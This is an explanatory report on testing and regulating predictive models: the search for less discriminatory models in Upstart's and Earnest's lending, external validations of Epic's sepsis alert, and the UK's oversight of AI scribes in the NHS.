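The search starts from the lender's existing model, known as the baseline. Testers train many candidates on the same loans, leaving out different variables or changing the settings that control training. They measure each candidate's accuracy and its AIR, then plot one against the other. Here are some invented candidates for the lender with the ratio of 0.80, with accuracy measured by AUROC:

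| Model | AUROC | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.780 | 48% | 60% | 0.80 |
| A | 0.778 | 51% | 60% | 0.85 |
| B | 0.772 | 54% | 60% | 0.90 |
| C | 0.770 | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| D | 0.750 | 57% | 60% | 0.95 |

Candidate C can be ruled out because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. A, B and D each lose some accuracy relative to the baseline in exchange for a smaller gap. A lender that tolerates no loss in AUROC would keep the baseline. One that tolerates a loss of 0.005 would choose A, one that tolerates 0.010 could choose B, and one that tolerates 0.030 could choose D. The table does not determine how much loss a lender should tolerate.

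The testers must also check other groups, because reducing a disparity for one group can create one for another, as Amsterdam found with a welfare fraud model. Relman Colfax gave the example of a model that raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The firm would accept that model because 0.98 is far above its threshold.

In a later report with the same title, Relman Colfax (2022) described the search on Upstart's model. Most candidate models were much less accurate or did not improve the approval ratio. The monitor concentrated on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It measured accuracy with Upstart's confidential error metric, on which a higher score is worse.

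| Change from Upstart's baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error metric | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees from the extra loans, while its lenders and investors would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates are shaky because they were calculated as if the baseline's predictions were true. They also leave out the money lenders could have made from applicants Upstart refused who would have repaid.

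Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the baseline did. Its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't mean a borrower can't afford the loan. Model 4 wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as likely defaulters, but it missed more of the people who did default.

The monitor then checked whether a small loss of accuracy in development would persist in later use. It trained simplified versions of a baseline and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on held-back loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019. The result suggests that some accuracy differences found in development matter little in practice, but it covers a single quarter. The monitor had also used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove,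 so the alternative benefited from information about the test period.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its baseline before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the method to future versions instead.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on when a less accurate model is good enough. The monitor estimated how much the baseline model's average error might vary by chance on different loans, and would accept an alternative whose average error fell within that range. Upstart compared the baseline and the alternative on the same loans and tested the difference directly.

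An invented example shows why the two methods can give opposite answers. A lender tests both models on five sets of loans and records the errors:

| Set of loans | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 485 | +5 |
| 2 | 500 | 505 | +5 |
| 3 | 520 | 525 | +5 |
| 4 | 490 | 495 | +5 |
| 5 | 510 | 515 | +5 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | +5 |

The alternative is worse than the baseline every time, so Upstart's method would reject it. But the baseline's results vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 7. The monitor's acceptable range is therefore 493 to 507, which includes the alternative's 505.

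Upstart's method is better at establishing whether two models differ, because it cancels out the effect of some sets of loans being harder for both. But the monitor wanted to know whether the difference was large enough to matter, and the monitor's range is an awkward measure of that because it shrinks as a lender tests on more data. On Upstart's loans, the range was 10 points either side with five test sets and would have been about 5 with the fifteen or more that Upstart normally used. Model 2, at 4.8 points, was within both ranges. With enough test sets it would have failed, even if its predictions and the borrowers had stayed the same.

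The monitor's objection to a strict standard is stronger. Developers tune the baseline model to do well on a chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score a little worse on it. A lender that accepts no drop in that score can search for a less discriminatory model before every update and almost never adopt one. Relman Colfax (2024) warned in the final report that such testing could become "window-dressing".

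Some lenders set a fixed tolerance, such as a 5% fall in their accuracy measure, because they would not rebuild a model over a fall of that size. This seems the most sensible of the three approaches, since it holds lenders to a standard they already use when discrimination isn't the issue. Upstart replied that it differs from a bank because it depends on capital from outside investors, who are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

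Investors might withdraw over a 3.6% fall in profit. The law was vague on whether they should have to accept that fall so that more Black applicants get loans, which is also a moral question. Under the federal commentary of the time, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, and others used looser wording. Relman Colfax knew of no ruling on a comparable search and accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

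Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It improved its testing before each model update and searches for alternatives when a group's AIR is below 0.90 and the gap is significant. Citing operating costs, it uses its newest technique for reducing approval gaps mainly when the ratio is below 0.80. Upstart claimed that its own alternative could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this. So the reports document the method well but do not establish whether Black applicants received more loans.

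### Earnest's untested models and automatic refusals

Relman Colfax looked for improvements with Upstart's cooperation, while the Massachusetts investigators looked for breaches of the law and published much less about how the models performed. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and Earnest, sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them all but settled for $2.5 million, so no court ruled on the evidence.

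Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. Staff chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default, so it was simple automation rather than machine learning. Until September 2017 the scorecard included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's borrowers default. An applicant with a good salary could lose points because other people from their college had failed to repay. The Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The settlement doesn't give approval rates, so readers can't calculate an adverse impact ratio (AIR).

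Staff judgement was another problem, because underwriters could override the scores until 2018 and might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions, according to the Attorney General. A model built to replicate past decisions reproduces the staff's preferences for every applicant, and the people they favoured may not be the ones who repay.

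Earnest also used fixed "knockout rules". Until June 2023, one of these automatically refused every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder (permanent resident), before anyone assessed their ability to repay. The rule didn't use a model, so the 2026 model risk guidance wouldn't cover it even at a bank.

Earnest had a policy that should have caught some of this. Staff had to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a written certificate. Refused applicants couldn't easily spot the problem either, because the menu staff used to pick the official reason for a refusal lacked some of the educational variables. When the real reason was missing, staff chose another one.

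The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the Cohort Default Rate, school rankings and the immigration rule. The company must test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. It must also keep an inventory of each model's training data, settings, dates of use and test results. An internal team oversees the work, and employees can report suspected bias to it without reprisals. Earnest must review its human decisions annually, check that the reasons it gives for refusals are accurate, and send the Attorney General a compliance report and then annual updates for three years.

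These requirements are strong on record-keeping but weaker on independence, because Earnest doesn't have to hire an outside reviewer. The settlement also sets no minimum AIR and no acceptable loss of accuracy. If Earnest's annual test finds a gap, the company will have to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce it, which is the question Upstart and its monitor disagreed on.

### The federal rule since July 2026

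On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, using a neutral-looking criterion is now a violation only if the lender uses it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. An approval gap like Upstart's would not be a violation without evidence of intent, even if the lender could easily reduce it.

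The CFPB argues that ECOA's text does not mention the effects of a lending practice, and that the original regulation relied on legislative history instead. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the bureau concluded this phrase does not refer to effects. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court relied on the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which recognised disparate impact in employment law. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* counts roughly 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed. It also notes that the new position breaks with nearly 50 years of practice, although that history does not settle what the statute means.

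The Trump administration also objects to disparate-impact liability on constitutional grounds. An executive order, quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination*, makes it policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible, partly to avoid violating the Constitution. The objection has some force against searching for less discriminatory models, because testers compare models using estimates of applicants' race. But the model they choose does not use race as an input, and without those estimates nobody could measure the gap between racial groups.

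Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May with its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). One co-plaintiff is BLDS, the firm of the statistician on the Upstart monitor's team. BLDS sells this kind of analysis, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a state association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement.

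A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people whom lenders refuse in the meantime. ECOA protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down (*ECOA's Safe Harbor*, National Law Review). The CFPB's change does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home loans. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

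### What Massachusetts still requires

Massachusetts used its general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices to act against Earnest, without a special AI law, as Metrey (2025) points out in *No AI Law?*. The Attorney General had warned in April 2024 that existing state consumer protection and discrimination laws apply to AI, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

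The new federal rule weakens part of that approach. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and therefore state law. A lender facing the same allegation today could argue that ECOA no longer covers unintended effects. But the Attorney General also alleged that the variable's discriminatory effect was unfair in itself, and that deploying models without reasonable safeguards, including tests for disparate impact, was a separate unfair practice. Neither of these claims depends entirely on the federal regulation, although a settlement doesn't establish that a court would accept them.

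Earnest's duty to test is a term of its settlement, so the federal change doesn't remove it. Other lenders have to judge how likely Massachusetts is to pursue them. Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives* warns that they will face conflicting state and federal priorities. A lender that uses one model nationwide may decide to keep testing it for disparate impact everywhere, since lending in Massachusetts carries the risk of state enforcement.

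## A sepsis alert used in hundreds of US hospitals

A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient became seriously ill, so it can check a prediction model much sooner than a lender can. Researchers have repeatedly checked the Epic Sepsis Model, and their results depend heavily on the hospital, the definition of sepsis and when during a patient's stay they read the score.

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It causes about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and have many other causes.

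Epic Systems sells the electronic records software many US hospitals use. In 2018 it added a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

### Version 1 at Michigan

The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. Epic developed it using data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

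*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, across 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.63, much closer to chance than Epic's figures were.

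The researchers then looked at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33% and positive predictive value (PPV) was 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis during their stay. They would have had to examine 109 to find one who would develop it within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

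Many of the 843 patients gained nothing from the alert because doctors were already treating them. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert might have helped one in every 38 patients it flagged.

### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before launch, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said a threshold of 6 might suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but a higher one would be better for ward doctors and nurses. It also argued that the 183 patients supported its case, since the alert could have caught people whom doctors might have missed.

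Epic is right that thresholds should depend on who answers the alerts. But with a higher threshold the model would have missed more than 1,709 cases, and its AUROC of 0.63 is the same at any threshold. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger, because a hospital might willingly examine 38 people to treat one case of sepsis earlier. That argument depends on whether staff keep responding to alerts when seven out of eight are wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

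Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each analysis identified sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. Testing an early warning requires knowing when the illness began, and billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, are a poor guide to that.

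### Version 1 elsewhere

The model's weak performance at Michigan does not appear to have been unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below the range Epic had reported.

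AUROC varied widely around this average, from 0.54 at the lowest site to 0.72 at the highest. Patel and colleagues put I², the share of this variation that reflects real differences between sites rather than chance, at 99.7%. With nearly a million patients, chance causes little variation, so I² would be high even if the sites differed only modestly. The range is a better guide than I² to the performance a hospital might expect.

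The 11 sites are also less varied than they sound, because nine belong to one hospital network and the other two results both come from Michigan, at different times. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, within the nine-hospital network, the model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients, where more people had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

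### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A score can look accurate because it reflects what doctors have already noticed. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. A nurse gives the patient antibiotics at 1:00 p.m. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score jumps at 1:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. A tester who compares the score with the criteria will credit the model with a warning almost two hours early, although the doctor suspected sepsis more than an hour before the score rose.

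A second Michigan team measured this effect on about 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. It calculated the AUROC three times:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

In its own account of the first result, the university says the model was correct 87% of the time. This is misleading because a model with an AUROC of 0.87 can still produce mostly false alarms.

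The result in the third row is nearly chance. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". The Michigan researchers wrote only that they suspected this. Early sepsis may also leave few traces in the record for any model to use. In either case, version 1 was of very little use to a hospital that bought it to alert doctors before they suspected anything.

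### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and a hospital can train it further on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 through 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. All four had trained it on local data before launch. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which each system's alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

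| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14% at the same four systems. The AUROCs Epic itself reported for version 2, from 0.83 to 0.86, were also reasonably accurate.

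But the AUROCs left out most of what a hospital needs to plan its staffing. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUROC, yet a larger share of its flags were false than in Oregon, because sepsis was far less common among its patients. The thresholds differed even more. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alert would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, and the AUROC would not have shown the problem.

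The table also leaves out patients who were septic almost on arrival. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the alert there caught about 42% of cases rather than 60%.

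Another difficulty is that doctors were receiving the alerts during the study. The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so if an alert led a doctor to order both, that could help the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the launch, which is reassuring, but version 1 had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rate may have contained some of the same bias.

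### What counts as sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided this problem by running version 2 with its scores hidden from staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores for 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis.

Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, requires a suspected infection and failing organs. SEP-1, the basis of hospital quality reporting, requires signs such as an abnormal temperature or pulse together with organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for public health statistics, requires a longer course of antibiotics.

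| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could honestly advertise 0.94 while a critic reports 0.85 just as honestly, because the figure depends on how sepsis is defined. A hospital should ask which definition matches the patients it wants to treat sooner, and how the vendor trained the model. The vendor trained version 2 on Sepsis-3 cases, so a hospital that judges it by SEP-1 is using a different standard from the one used in training.

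The choice of patients matters at least as much. About 68% of the encounters were people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most were obviously not septic, so they were easy to rank below the septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to rank, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, well below the overall 0.89. Ward nurses care for admitted patients, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how well the alert works for the people they treat.

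At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the alert would have caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged about one encounter in five, and nearly nine in ten of those flags would have been false. At any higher threshold, at least half of the flags would still have been false.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the Michigan test of timing. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis. The researchers conclude that performance held up before doctors recognised sepsis, which understates the drop. But in the four health systems, the same restriction lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02. Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than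 version 1 did.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A five-day hospital stay produces 480 scores for one patient, and researchers have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a woman's score passes the threshold for an hour on Monday, then stays low until she develops sepsis on Thursday. A researcher who judges the predictions once per patient may count her as a success, with three days' warning. A researcher who judges each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours counts four false alarms on Monday and 32 missed warnings on Thursday.

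In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A nurse who examined one of those patients when the alert appeared would probably have found no sepsis to treat.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. Patient-level scoring gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one, while prediction-level scoring gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

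They argue that evaluating the model per patient overstates its performance. For patients with sepsis, they had used only the highest score from the last eight hours before sepsis, which left out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

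Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can suppress a later correct alert. If a hospital validates the model without the silencing rule and then turns the rule on, it hasn't tested the system it is using.

The Tufts figures probably understate how well the model performs in hospitals that train it locally, because Tufts tested the standard version. The Tufts preprint has also not been peer reviewed. Other researchers who also scored individual predictions got better results: 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and between 0.75 and 0.86 in the four health systems. The Tufts team calculated performance for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so recognising that new arrivals are at greater risk did not raise the model's score. This test is stricter,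 but reasonable for a hospital that mainly wants to protect patients already on its wards.

### A model that transferred well

Some sepsis models stay accurate at hospitals other than the ones they were built for. Duke University's health system built Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four emergency departments.

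This result is better than any for version 1 of Epic's model in the meta-analysis, but the comparison isn't quite fair. All four sites were emergency departments, where sepsis is easier to predict than on wards, and they belonged to one organisation. Duke staff helped to run the test. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of Epic's model also reached 0.90 in the emergency department.

Ranking patients well didn't remove the false alarms either. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25 for Sepsis Watch at Summa and 0.24 for Epic's version 2 at Mass General Brigham.

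### Whether the alerts help patients

None of these validations measured whether the alert reduced deaths. That can't be inferred from its accuracy, because staff may ignore an accurate alert or be about to treat the patient anyway, and even a mediocre alert could help if it brings a pharmacist to the bedside sooner.

Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) reported the most encouraging figure for Epic's model. They compared patients before and after one health system introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues point out that the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are thinking about sepsis may record more mild cases.

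That alone could produce a large apparent benefit. Suppose staff record 100 sepsis patients before the alert is introduced, and 20 die. If they afterwards record 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, plus 50 mild cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% and the odds of death fall by 38%, although the alert has saved nobody.

A randomised trial avoids this. At MetroHealth, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which the sepsis warning was visible and also went to a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the warning group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The hospital used version 1 of Epic's model, which performs poorly in many validations. The trial is stronger evidence of benefit than any AUROC, but it was small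 and can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist.

Researchers have also studied outcomes under TREWS, a rival alert that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts its lower death rates with the poor record of Epic's model, and suggests that involving clinicians from the start was a major reason for the difference. But the TREWS researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer, and did not assign patients to these groups at random. Clinicians may respond faster on quiet shifts or to patients whose illness is easier to recognise, and those patients might have done better anyway.

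Live use also makes later testing harder. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, warns that an alert may lead clinicians to treat people who would never have developed sepsis. Their records then enter the data that developers use to update the model. A hospital that has recorded results from a silent trial can at least compare the later data with them.

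### How many hospitals test

Patel and colleagues recommend that every hospital run such models silently before using them. Many hospitals appear to do less. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most of which got them from the supplier of their records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. A later federal analysis found that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024.

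Even these figures may be too high, since a hospital that only briefly reviewed one model's results can report that it tests. The lower figure for bias is a concern because differences between groups can be large. At Tufts, version 2 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis. The figure for younger patients is rough because it is based on only 54 cases, but the overall sensitivity of 62% doesn't show either problem.

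Hospitals with high profit margins, hospitals in larger systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test. Small independent hospitals have less money, fewer analysts and fewer patients to test on. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for training version 2 locally. Critical access hospitals are small and usually rural, and Mass General Brigham's two had 11,215 eligible encounters between them in five and a half months. At their average rate, one such hospital would need almost three years to reach 35,000.

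Measuring the result would be difficult too. Each of those two hospitals had about 50 Sepsis-3 cases in the study period. If the alert caught 30 of 50, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Small hospitals could pool their data, although version 1's performance varied considerably even within one network. A sensible compromise would be for hospitals to share the validation work and each count their own alerts and missed cases.

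### What the FDA and the accreditors ask

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets other conditions. In September 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Staff answering an urgent alert have little time to examine the reasoning behind it.

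In January 2026 the FDA loosened this guidance, mainly for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions still generally counts as a device. The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis model. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) describes its development. The public evidence on Epic's model comes from the hospitals that tested it.

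Even FDA authorisation would not replace local testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. A recall can mean a software fix rather than removal from the market. Because a recall requires someone to notice the fault, the share of devices recalled, about 6%, may be low partly because little checking is done.

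The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has more direct influence over what they do day to day. In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI, find out how a supplier tested its product, assess risk and bias, and monitor performance after launch. They also ask hospitals to train staff, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

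This is good advice, and confidential reporting could help small hospitals learn about faults they have too few patients to detect themselves. But the guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can keep its accreditation without ever counting how many septic patients its alert missed.

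## AI note-taking and record summaries in the British health service

A mistake in a clinical note is harder to discover than a false sepsis alert. If a note wrongly records that a patient takes a drug, the error can stay in the record for years, and other staff may treat it as fact.

An AI scribe, such as Hyperscribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the note. About 40% of UK GPs (family doctors) reportedly use one (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*). Healthwatch England, which represents patients, has found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). The main safeguard in the National Health Service (NHS) is that clinicians are supposed to check every note before relying on it.

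### From a conversation to a note

TORTUS, a scribe that British hospitals, GPs and emergency services use, works in a typical way. A speech-recognition model transcribes the recording, and a large language model turns the transcript into a structured note, following a template that the clinician or organisation can customise. It can also draft a referral letter and suggest clinical codes, the standard labels for conditions and treatments. Clinicians can use a "context box" to type in extra facts, such as an examination finding that nobody said aloud.

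Errors can arise at each step. Suppose a patient takes hydroxyzine for itching and the software transcribes this as "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug. The language model cannot check the recording, so it writes a fluent note containing the wrong drug.

The language model can also invent details. One TORTUS note recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the transcript supported this. A doctor investigating the patient's lungs might then dismiss a cause that nobody had asked about. A scribe can also omit a side effect the patient mentioned in passing, or infer too much, for example by recording a migraine diagnosis because the patient's mother suspected migraine.

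### The supplier's safety case and the hospital's

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a hospital should check that the supplier has met DCB0129 and then do its own work under DCB0160. It appoints a clinical safety officer and writes a safety case, a monitoring plan and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the hospital will control it.

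The two standards are separate because only the hospital can check some of the assumptions in the supplier's safety case. For example, a supplier might list "wrong drug in note" as a hazard and name the clinician's review as the control. If the hospital's clinicians don't have time for that review between ten-minute appointments, the safety case depends on a false assumption.

NHS England also tells hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They should confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents, since it may do worse with regional dialects, speech impairments or speakers of English as a second language. A pilot can last up to four months and doesn't exempt the supplier from the rules. Hospitals don't need explicit consent from patients to use a scribe during their care, but must be open about using one, according to Digital Health's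 *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

Since January 2026 hospitals have also had a national registry of scribe suppliers, who certify themselves. NHS England checks that their paperwork is complete but does not endorse their products, so a listing is weak evidence that a scribe works.

### When a scribe is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Whether software counts as a device depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer defines through its instructions, labels and advertising. Manufacturers can certify devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, themselves. An independent approved body must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

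NHS England's guidance used to treat a scribe that summarises with generative AI as a likely medical device, and the registry required at least Class I registration. On 29 July 2026 the regulator took a different view in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Its worked examples include these:

| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises the conversation for a clinician to review | No |
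| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Produces the same summary, but the manufacturer claims it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers "insights" that include possible diagnoses | Yes |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The first and third products differ only in their advertising. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that regulators may treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them. The college, a professional body for doctors, also argues that a scribe makes a judgement whenever it selects what is important enough to include. This is a good argument, because a summary that leaves out chest pain can change a diagnosis even if it makes no recommendation.

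The technology industry's trade body, techUK, supports the MHRA. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) describes most scribes as administrative tools and the earlier device requirement as a cautious, interim position. It adds that hospitals can still insist on device status when they buy scribes.

No approved body was checking how Class I manufacturers monitored their products, so the change does not remove that outside check. But Class I manufacturers have legal duties to manage risks and monitor their devices in use. If a scribe is no longer a device, those duties no longer apply, and a hospital that wants the same commitments has to put them in the contract.

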